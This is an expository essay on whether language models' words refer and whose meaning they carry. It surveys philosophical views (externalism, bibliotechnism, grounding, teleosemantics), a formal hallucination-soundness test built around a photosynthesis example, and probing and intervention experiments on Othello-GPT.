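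The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, for which Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons. The program that splits text into tokens picks out frequent strings, which need not be units of meaning. "Bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if the model has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens. And the same kind of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in the network marks its numbers as encoding language.

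The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers that enter the first layer, before the model takes the surrounding text into account. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of the model BERT in which the different senses of ambiguous words formed separate clusters. The argument from training is also inconclusive, because a system might develop representations of things other than tokens in order to predict tokens.

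These replies don't show that models have the required intentions. A cluster of hidden states for one sense of "bat" might help a reader work out which sense fits, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye are asking what makes that sense the right one. In Sita's case, the context pointed to the wrong sense. But on their own account of implicit intentions, whether a model has these intentions depends on whether it has internal states that stand for bats, or for Peano, and that lead it to print the word. How such a state could come to stand for anything is a separate problem, but a description of the training task doesn't rule out that it could.

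### Do words refer, or only people?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject the externalism behind the argument. They are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in a speaker's mind.

Baggio and Murphy first object to the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. Kripke and Putnam's examples are mostly names and words for natural kinds. It is harder to say what a chain of uses of "democracy" leads back to, if not a concept. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and a model has no obvious location. Whom "us" and "them" refer to often depends on whom the speaker has in mind. This objection doesn't apply to "Peano", and Baggio and Murphy at first accept the argument for names and similar words.

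Baggio and Murphy then give a more general argument that none of a model's words refer. They hold that even if a word's referent lies outside the speaker's head, the speaker's mental states determine how the word refers and which theory of reference applies to it. They also follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people, rather than words, refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail look the same to a reader, who treats them differently because Luke presumably meant something. According to Baggio and Murphy, models cannot intend to communicate, so neither the models nor their words refer.

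The argument depends mainly on Strawson's claim that only people refer. If he is right, the history of the word "Peano" cannot make a model's use of it refer. Baggio and Murphy treat it as obvious that models lack communicative intentions, but that is also disputed.

They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think it is obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow even if this model became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree, because no history connects the ants' "Peano" to Peano. The case counts against treating fluency as evidence of reference, since the two models would be equally fluent.

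### Photocopies and new names

Suppose the wind blows a page from a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier. Nobody intends to make the copies, but the name on them still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald use this case in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to explain *derivative* reference, which a copy inherits from words that somebody wrote or spoke. They call their application of this idea to language models *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model, like a library or a printing press, transmits meaning that people created and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own.

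Unlike a photocopier, a model prints sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin their explanation with a simple program that draws single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and can refer. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like letters that the wind forms in sand. A second program replaces the name in a real sentence with another name and prints "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a meaningful original.

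They argue that language models preserve something similar, which they call *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A generated sentence gets both its intelligibility and the reference of its words from the training text.

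Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning but deny that models preserve meaning in the same way. They support this with their English* case. A model trained on English* would print the same strings as one trained on English, so, they argue, models respond to statistics rather than to intelligibility. But English* is intelligible to its speakers, so the case changes what the texts mean without changing how intelligible they are. Working on statistics doesn't rule out preserving meaning either, since a photocopier responds only to marks on paper and its copies still refer.

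Bibliotechnism therefore explains "Peano" fairly well, but new names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and tell the story of their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before, the name can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

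One might doubt that the name refers to Robespierre at all, because most of the details would also fit his ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to only one of them, something besides the text may have to determine which.

Their second example avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Suppose it draws a boat and calls the mast "Torvel". That mast didn't exist until the model drew it, so no earlier use of "Torvel" can refer to it. On Kripke's account, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Either the model has such an intention, or someone else's intention makes the name refer, or Kripke's account is wrong, or "Torvel" doesn't refer.

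### Borrowing intentions from designers and users

Human intentions can cover cases that nobody had in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends each an automated message addressed to "SAMUEL". No employee is thinking of either man, yet the name in each message refers to only one of them. The essay explains this by the general intentions of the programmers and bank staff, together with the fact that the customer entered his name on a form.

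The essay extends this explanation to ChatGPT, whose sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermostat has no intentions, but its display is true or false because somebody designed it to show the temperature. An exact duplicate of the model that formed by accident would print the same sentences without stating any truths.

The argument depends on the premise that designers' general intentions can fix what a particular word refers to. In the bank's case, a record links each "Samuel" to a customer. ChatGPT has no such record for "Peano", and its designers may never have thought about the mathematician. Its use of the word seems to be connected to him through the training text, so the explanation again relies on the chain of use.

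The essay rejects that chain and argues against the philosopher Steffen Koch. Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design plays the role Kripke gave to the speaker's intention, because models are built to go on using words as their training texts use them. The essay claims that training uses posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's account of how it works, which, as the author recognises, draws on published descriptions rather than on introspection. The photocopier is a problem for this argument too, because it doesn't process sentences as sentences either.

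Lederman and Mahowald have a different objection to the view that designers' intentions make a model's words refer. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the same new name referred when the first team's model printed it but not when the second team's did. Some philosophers instead explain reference by the feedback people give a model in later training, but models without this training also print text that seems meaningful.

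Perhaps the user who asks for a new name intends it to refer to whatever the model describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if a random process happened to produce the same request, the model's answer would seem to refer just as well.

Readers are another possible source of reference. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), hold that the right interpretation of a system's words is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from the croak, though it wouldn't be an English word. Lederman and Mahowald still think readers are the most promising source for anyone who wants to explain how new names refer without attributing intentions to models.

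They themselves suggest that models may have intentions after all. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. The explanation must be accurate, apply to a wide range of situations and be easier to use than a description of the mechanism. An interpretationist could then say that the model intended "Torvel" to refer to the mast. Such an intention doesn't require consciousness or any particular structure inside the model.

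Lederman and Mahowald count new names as some evidence that models have attitudes of this kind, but this evidence is only as strong as the judgement that the names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the more cautious view that ordinary words in a model's text refer derivatively and its new names don't refer.

### Theories of language and theories of mind

Most of these disputes are about whether a model has the mental states that a speaker has. Grindrod thinks this is the wrong place to start. Philosophers have one set of theories about how thoughts and perceptions come to be about things, and another about how words do. He argues that models probably don't meet the conditions in the theories of thought and perception if they have only learned to predict text, but that their outputs are words and should be judged by the theories about words. He applies two of these.

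The first comes from Gareth Evans, who criticised Kripke's appeal to intentions with the example of "Madagascar". The name once belonged to part of the African mainland. Europeans who meant to use it as others did misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Evans later described names in terms of *naming practices*, which are bodies of information that a community associates with a person or thing. *Producers* deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it.

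Peano's students were producers of the practice of using the name "Peano", and everyone who uses it today is a consumer. Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, because they have absorbed the information associated with a name and can use it flexibly. Unlike people, models are never producers of any such practice. If he is right, a model's isolation from the world doesn't affect whether its use of "Peano" refers, since no living speaker has met Peano either.

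But Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which practice they are using when several people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts, such as later conversation, could settle it instead. He therefore has to assume that people can follow a convention without forming a new intention each time. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he points out that this could be true even if intentions explain how the convention arose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that only an intention can settle which convention someone is following.

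Grindrod's second theory, from Ruth Millikan, relies less on intentions. On her account, people keep using a word because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function. A declarative sentence has the function of producing a belief in the hearer, even when it fails to. When ants trace "Peano", the word's function has nothing to do with why the letters appear. Grindrod argues that the function partly explains why a model prints the word, because training has made the model sensitive to the reasons people used it.

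He accepts that a person repeats a word partly because it has worked in conversation, while a model repeats it because it worked for the people who wrote its training text. Whether that is enough for the model's words to refer depends on how closely a word's history must resemble the usual human one, and Millikan's theory, as Grindrod presents it, has no standard for this.

### True, false or neither

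The views differ on whether the model's sentence about Peano is false.

| View | What "Peano" refers to in the model's sentence | Is the sentence false? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Peano, if the model's use has the right history | Yes, on that condition |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing | Only on the reading that people give it |
| Baggio and Murphy | Nothing, though the text can be about Peano | Yes, if being about Peano is enough |
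| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Peano, because of what the designers intended | Yes |
| Lederman and Mahowald, on bibliotechnism | Peano, derivatively | Yes |
| Grindrod | Peano, through existing linguistic practice | Yes |

No view on which the model's words refer requires the model to treat the sentence as false or to have any opinion about Peano. A photocopy of Luke's message would also be false, even though a photocopier has no opinions.

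Baggio and Murphy want to be able to say where a model's biography of Peano is wrong. They worry that if its words mean only what readers take them to mean, truth becomes a contest between interpretations. They therefore suggest that a text can be *about* Peano even if nobody has used it to refer to him, in the sense that the same words written by a person would be about him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the result that Baggio and Murphy want to avoid. They say readers pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the text and give it an *ersatz* meaning, which they can learn from. They recommend the interpretation likely to yield the most knowledge. But a reader who knows some logic could make the Peano sentence true by taking "Peano" to mean Gödel, and nobody would read it that way. The pretence therefore has to determine the reading, whether or not the result is useful. A fact-checker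 can mark the sentence wrong on any of these views, although for Hattiangadi and Schoubye the mark applies to the reading rather than the sentence itself.

Whether a name refers matters more when the name is new. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, then "Marion Starlight died in 1794" is true. On the cautious version of bibliotechnism, the name refers to nobody, so the sentence isn't a true statement about Robespierre, even if every reader recognises him.

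## An answer about photosynthesis: is the meaning the model's own or its readers'?

A fact-checker can mark an answer wrong without a theory of reference, as long as there is something to check it against. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) define this check exactly and apply it to a simple case, in which a user called Alice asks a chatbot for the primary inputs of photosynthesis, the process by which plants use light to make sugar. They also argue that any meaning the chatbot's answer has comes from people. Other philosophers think that states inside a model can be about water or light in their own right.

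"Admissible" again applies to propositions, this time on the stricter standard that good sources warrant them.

### Checking an answer against its sources

Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from Alice's question to a set of propositions. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from those texts in situation h, which covers what Alice already knows and what she wants to find out. On the model's route, Alice types a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens, and she interprets the string. P_AI(h) is the resulting set of propositions. The string itself is only text, and it takes a reader to get a proposition from it, for example by reading "Light" as the claim that light is an input.

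An answer is *sound* if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition in the answer is also in the benchmark set. Any proposition that isn't in the benchmark is a hallucination. For Alice's question, the benchmark is {light, CO2, water}, where each word is short for the claim that the thing is an input. The first two answers below come from the paper, and the other two follow from its definitions.

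| Answer | P_AI(h) | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Light and CO2 | {light, CO2} | Yes, though incomplete |
| Light, CO2 and soil | {light, CO2, soil} | No, because of soil |
| Light, and the plant gives off oxygen | {light, gives off oxygen} | No, though both claims are true |
| A refusal to answer | The empty set | Yes |

A refusal is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Floridi and colleagues count this as a strength of the framework, since it credits a model for admitting ignorance. But a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, so soundness can't be the only measure of a good answer.

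A true claim can be a hallucination if the sources don't warrant it. In the paper's example, a support chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about Python programming. The answer is unsound because the chatbot is supposed to draw on Klarna's customer-service documents, which don't cover Python. This is an unusual use of the word "hallucination", though a company might well want to know when its chatbot gives answers that its documents don't support.

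A false claim, however, is sound if it comes from the sources. Under the framework, texts can contain errors and support conflicting interpretations. If a text that Alice could reasonably consult lists soil as an input, soil belongs to P_human(h) and the second answer in the table becomes sound. Floridi and colleagues call the benchmark "ground truth", but they accept that the test compares an answer with human sources rather than with the world.

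The verdict also depends on how Alice reads the answer. If she takes "Light and CO2" as a complete list, the answer implies that water isn't an input, which contradicts the benchmark. In the framework, P_AI(h) includes every plausible reading, so if this one is plausible, the paper's example of a sound answer is unsound.

Randomness causes a similar problem. P_AI(h) includes everything the model has a nonzero probability of printing. Under unrestricted random sampling, that means any string, so the set contains the soil claim and every other claim text can express, and no question would have a sound answer. The examples avoid this by looking at one output at a time, and Floridi and colleagues suggest adding probabilities as an extension.

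Ambiguous prompts make the test stricter. Suppose Alice and a gardener both type "What do plants take in?" Alice is asking about photosynthesis, and the gardener wants to know what the roots absorb. If Alice's benchmark is {light, CO2, water} and the gardener's is {water, minerals}, the only claim safe for both is that plants take in water. In general, an answer is safe for every possible sender if it makes only claims that appear in all of their benchmarks.

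### Does inclusion amount to entailment?

Floridi and colleagues describe their test as one of entailment. A set of propositions entails a proposition if that proposition is true in every possible world where all the members of the set are true, so a set can entail propositions that aren't among its members.

Suppose possible worlds differ only in which of light, CO2, water and soil are inputs. There are 16 such worlds, and the three benchmark propositions are all true in two of them, one with soil as an input and one without. "Light or soil is an input" is true in both, so the benchmark entails it. But it isn't one of the three propositions, so an answer that included it would be unsound. The same goes for "Light and water are both inputs", if a reader takes it as a single proposition.

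Inclusion therefore guarantees entailment, but an answer can follow from the benchmark and still fail the inclusion test. Inclusion and entailment match if the benchmark is *closed under logical consequence*, meaning it already contains everything it entails. In the example, the closed benchmark contains every proposition that is true in both remaining worlds, which is 2^14 = 16,384 of the 65,536 possible propositions. "Soil is not an input" isn't among them, because it is true in only one of the two worlds. For an answer that denies soil is an input to pass, the benchmark would also need to contain the claim that the inputs it lists are the only ones.

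Closing the benchmark causes a problem when sources conflict. If one text lists water as an input and another denies it, no world makes everything in the benchmark true, so the benchmark entails every proposition. Once closed, it would contain the claim about soil along with every other claim, and no answer could be a hallucination. One solution is to close each consistent source separately, but then someone has to decide which sources count.

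### What training on true text can guarantee

A model can print falsehoods even if it has learned only from true sentences, as Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proves. The proof uses two functions. R assigns each sentence s the state of the world that it describes, and V assigns that state 1 if it obtains and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence is true if V(R(s)) = 1. The model learns the probability f of a sentence given a training text C and a prompt P, but training never gives it V. So whatever V is,

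f(s | C, P, V) = f(s | C, P).

The most probable sentence can therefore be false. This can happen even when every sentence in C is true, because the model can produce a sentence that doesn't paraphrase any of them. A model trained only on true sentences about light, water and roots in soil might still list soil as an input to photosynthesis.

Bouyamourn also says the probabilities a model learns may be independent of what sentences refer to and whether they are true. But the theorems show only that training on text doesn't guarantee truth, and the independence holds only once the training text is fixed. If plants didn't take in water, botanists would have written different textbooks, and the model would have learned different probabilities.

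For example, suppose it is equally likely beforehand that water is or isn't an input, an author has a 95% chance of getting this right, and a model repeats what the author wrote. The model's answer then has a 95% chance of being true, even though the facts about plants make no further difference to what the model prints once the author has written the text. The same is true of a student who learns only from that author's book. Bouyamourn accepts something like this in a footnote, pointing out that encyclopedia authors have already observed and described the world.

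The theorems don't show that a model's words lack referents either, since R gives every sentence a referent from the start.

Bouyamourn's remedy is a program that collects evidence, has the model propose an answer, and prints the answer only if it paraphrases a claim in the evidence. Otherwise it prints "I don't know." The program comes close to implementing the soundness test, and it is just as narrow. It would reject "Light or soil is an input", which follows from the evidence but doesn't paraphrase any of it.

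### Where the meaning comes from

Even if a model's answer about photosynthesis is sound, the model may not mean anything by it. Philosophers call a system's intentionality, or capacity to be about something, *original* if the system has it by itself and *derived* if it comes from interpreters. A textbook's sentence about water has derived intentionality, since it is about water because people use the words that way. On most views, a botanist's thought about water has original intentionality because it doesn't need anyone to interpret it.

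Two older arguments suggest that a program's symbols have only derived intentionality. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to pass back characters that they read as good answers. Searle wouldn't understand the conversation, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man inside doesn't.

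In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a program could mean anything apart from what people read into them, a question he called the *symbol grounding problem*. His example is a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It can look up one string of characters and find others, but it never learns which things they stand for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same problem arises for language models, which use vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

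According to Floridi and colleagues, language models get round this problem without solving it. Botanists have observed plants and must justify what they write to other botanists. Perception, causal contact and the practice of giving reasons connect their words to the world. A model trained on those words learns how people write about photosynthesis, but it has no experience of plants, and nobody can hold it responsible for a claim. On this view, its answers depend on meaning that people have already supplied, and Alice supplies the rest when she reads the string as a statement about plants.

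Floridi and colleagues cite their diagram of the two routes as formal support. In it, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow. But they chose to draw it that way and stipulated that a person does the interpreting, so the diagram clarifies their view but gives no independent reason to accept it. Most people's knowledge of photosynthesis also comes from text, so the view has to rest on a difference between human readers and models. Presumably the difference is that human readers have experienced water and sunlight, even if they have never studied a leaf.

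Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* takes a different view that also gives readers a large role. It starts from how maps and scientific models represent things. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, because there are norms for its proper use. Developers select the text a language model trains on, then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of texts its makers consider appropriate, and doesn't directly represent the world.

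On this account, the answer to Alice is an imaginary member of that class, and her conversation with the chatbot is a kind of fiction. If she copies the answer into her homework, she turns it into a real claim. But this account describes the whole model as a tool, and states inside a tool might represent something that the tool as a whole doesn't.

### States that refer because of their history

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some states inside language models refer, and that part of the disagreement arises because people use "grounding" to mean five different things.

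| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of water to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Water itself |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how water looks and feels |
| Relational | Other words or concepts, such as "liquid" |
| Communicative | The shared understanding of people in a conversation |
| Epistemic | Information about water in a store of knowledge |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other four kinds of grounding connect it to further representations, which leaves open what those representations are about. Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, but a mental image of water can help ground the word "water" only if the image is already about water.

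To explain how a state comes to refer, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that explain content partly by function, often called *teleosemantics*. For example, when a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. The firing carries information about flies because flies cause it, just as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire, so the theories also require that the frog use the information and that its ancestors survived partly because their cells responded to flies. Detecting flies is therefore the cells' function. This history also makes error possible, because if the cells fire at a passing pellet, they have failed at their function and misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

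A state therefore needs a causal-informational link to what it represents, and a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. The first requirement is easier for a language model to meet. Plants affect botanists, botanists write about plants, and training on their texts changes the model. The chain is long, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar one, as did Luke's use of "Peano".

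For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training in which people rank a model's answers. Predicting the next token only requires the model to match text. But raters also judge whether answers are true, and the truth of "plants take in water" depends on plants. This training gives the model an additional function, which is to produce true statements. If it tells Alice that soil is an input, it fails at that function, much as the frog's cells do when they fire at a pellet.

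A prompt may briefly have the same effect. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colour words. It did well, and whether a code was right depended on the colour itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the prompt temporarily gave the model a function that concerns the world, without changing its weights. They don't think the match between the model's colour representations and real colours is enough for reference, because it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. More tentatively, they think text prediction alone could be enough in closed domains such as board games.

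In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the second requirement in terms of selection. Evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because the information it carried was useful. They also consider that a model's states might have "alien" content that doesn't match human concepts. The state behind the word "water" in Alice's answer might then stand for something other than water, though any English speaker would take the word to mean water. So even if the model has original intentionality, a reader can't assume that the content of its states matches the usual meaning of the words it prints.

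They don't claim that a model with such states understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is.

### Why pictures and robots may not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether a model needs a camera or a body in order to refer. They imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds. This model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But like a model trained on text, it would have learned from records produced by people's contact with the world, though its records would contain far more information about the world.

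Training on images isn't sufficient, in their view, because the training has to have the right standard of success. Their example is CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They find nothing in this training that gives CLIP's states the function of being right about the world. A body isn't sufficient either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures don't train the language model. And if a model trained only on text can meet both requirements, neither pictures nor a body is necessary.

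The conclusion about CLIP is open to doubt. If predicting moves in a game can give a state the function of tracking the board, then matching captions to pictures might also give a state the function of tracking dogs.

Bodies do matter when they are part of the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent in a virtual world that learns an invented name, such as "dax", for an object and is rewarded for picking up the right one. They have little doubt that its representation of the name refers. In the later post, they make a similar point about recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Training preserves at least some of these models' states because they help the robot bring about particular results.

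Floridi and colleagues agree that pictures don't solve the grounding problem, but for another reason. They regard a digital image as more human-made content, and they hold that even a robot only processes representations of sensor data. An eye also turns light into signals, but they say human perception is different because it is experiential. They don't give a test that would show when a machine had such experience.

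### Does borrowed contact count?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory built on frogs doesn't carry over to language models. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the essay cites work from February 2026.) A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers from the mistake. A language model's training favours text that raters approve of. The raters have contact with the world, but the model receives only their judgements about text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

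Another part of the objection is that a causal history with something differs from a live connection to it. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly disappears, but nothing inside a trained model would change if water disappeared from every plant on Earth. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. "Outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum to them, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

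Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth that someone has carried to Mars. That map is still about Earth, so the example shows that the model's information can be out of date, not that it isn't about anything. Many human beliefs also lack a live connection to their subject. A student's belief about photosynthesis, for example, doesn't change from moment to moment with what happens inside leaves. Cojocariu answers that people first form patterns of experience by encountering things and then attach words to those patterns, whereas a model starts with the words, and no amount of text can supply the earlier stage. This would explain why the student and the model differ, but only if reference requires learning in that order, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny.

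Everyone in this dispute accepts that a text-trained model is connected to the world through people, but they disagree about whether this makes its intentionality derived. A state's content can be derived in the sense that it wouldn't have arisen without other people, as with most people's thoughts about enriched uranium, or in the sense that it exists only because somebody interprets the state, as with ink on a page. Floridi and colleagues reply that any tracking of the world by a model's states is parasitic on human grounding. This establishes derivation in the first sense, but their conclusion that the meaning belongs only to people requires the second, which the first doesn't imply.

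The point about raters is harder to answer. If every rater wrongly believed that soil is an input of photosynthesis, training would favour states that led to the soil answer, and the function of those states would seem to be agreeing with raters rather than being right about plants. The frog case has a similar difficulty, because the function of the frog's cells might be to detect flies or small dark moving things, and both descriptions fit the cells' history. In practice, raters can look up the answer, so their judgements partly depend on the facts about plants.

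But Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that particular states survived training because they carried information about, say, water, and a general connection between ratings and facts doesn't establish that. The same training also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness, so a state could have survived for other reasons. To test whether states survived because of the information they carried, researchers would have to probe and intervene on them, and compare the model before and after the training that is supposed to have selected them.

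## Othello moves and taxi routes: worlds whose states are fully known

Probes and interventions are easiest to judge in a small world whose state is fully known. In the board game Othello, a short program can work out what is on each square from the list of moves, so researchers can compare a model's hidden states with the real board after each move. They can do the same with taxi routes on a known street map.

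Here, a continuation of a game or route is "admissible" if a model gives it more than a negligible probability. The rules of Othello, or the street map, determine which continuations are legal, and some of the tests below compare the legal continuations with the admissible ones.

### Three conditions and three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes an experiment for each of three conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. The hidden states must carry information about a property of the input, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

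A probe tests whether the information is there. Harding measures the information that a hidden state h carries about a property Z as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new inputs (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) can't fall below H(Z | h). A low enough loss therefore guarantees that h carries information about Z. A high loss guarantees nothing, because another probe might do better.

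To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers erase that information and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the model does use it, the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Without the information that the subject is singular, it should give each verb about 50%. A switch to 99% "was" would not be evidence that the model had used the subject's number. Harding would train further probes to check that other properties survive the change. Nobody can check them all, so she treats the evidence as a matter of degree.

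To illustrate error, Harding imagines that the model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because a hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. She would test this by changing the state to mark "waltzes" as a noun and checking whether the judgement improves. In the Othello experiments, researchers do the reverse, writing a false value into a correct state and predicting which mistakes the model will make.

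*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, arguing that neither a representation nor a misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Whether or not error belongs in the definition, inducing a misrepresentation is a demanding test because researchers have to predict which wrong outputs will follow.

### A model that has seen only move lists

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times during a game, but a list of moves does not record these changes.

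In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on such lists. Their model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Nothing in its input shows that C4 is next to B4, that discs have two colours or that there is a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000.

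On new games, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, and the version trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time. An untrained network did so 93.29% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version on random games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

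### Reading the board from hidden states

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later probed the same model with different labels. The table shows the accuracy of both teams' probes at each probe's best layer in the random-game version and at the same layer of an untrained network.

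| Probe | Labels | Trained model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, weighted sum | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 72.4% |
| Li and colleagues, small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Nanda and colleagues, weighted sum | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 34.4% |

An untrained network can reach 74% accuracy because even random weights preserve information about the moves. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board. On average, about half the squares are occupied, so a probe that could identify the occupied squares but had to guess their colours would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is close to the untrained network's 26% error rate. Training seems mainly to add information about the colours, which depend on the whole history of captures.

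Probes that compute a weighted sum did little better on the trained model than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was not linear. Nanda and colleagues found that the model does represent the board linearly, but it codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by its color.

The original labels failed because no weighted sum can tell black discs from white ones using only the disc's owner and the player to move. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. To detect black discs, a weighted sum am + bt + c would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two values gives 2c, so c must be positive. The sum would also have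 to be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those values also add to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements, but a small neural network can still recover the colours because it is not limited to weighted sums.

The untrained figure of 34.4% in the last row is a poor baseline, since a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Nanda and colleagues give a better one. Guessing the most common label for each square at each stage of the game is right 61.8% of the time, still far below 99.6%.

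### Making the model play on a false board

To test whether the model uses this information about the board, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states so that the probe's output was a board with one disc of the wrong colour. They used gradient descent, repeatedly changing the hidden state in small steps that brought the probe's output closer to this false board. They then compared the N moves that would be legal on the false board with the model's top N predictions, counting the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included.

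On average, the edited model made 0.12 such errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if the edit had not changed its predictions. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 cases with boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model is very unlikely to have memorised which moves are legal on those boards.

An edit at a single layer often did not last. In one example, the team changed the colour of the disc on C4 at one layer, but the next layer's hidden state showed the original colour, presumably because that layer could still use unedited information about the game. The change lasted only when the team repeated the edit at later layers.

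Nanda and colleagues changed the model's representation of the board using only addition. For each square, they took the direction in state space that their probe used for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. So the labels "mine" and "yours" are better than "black" and "white" both for reading the board and for changing it.

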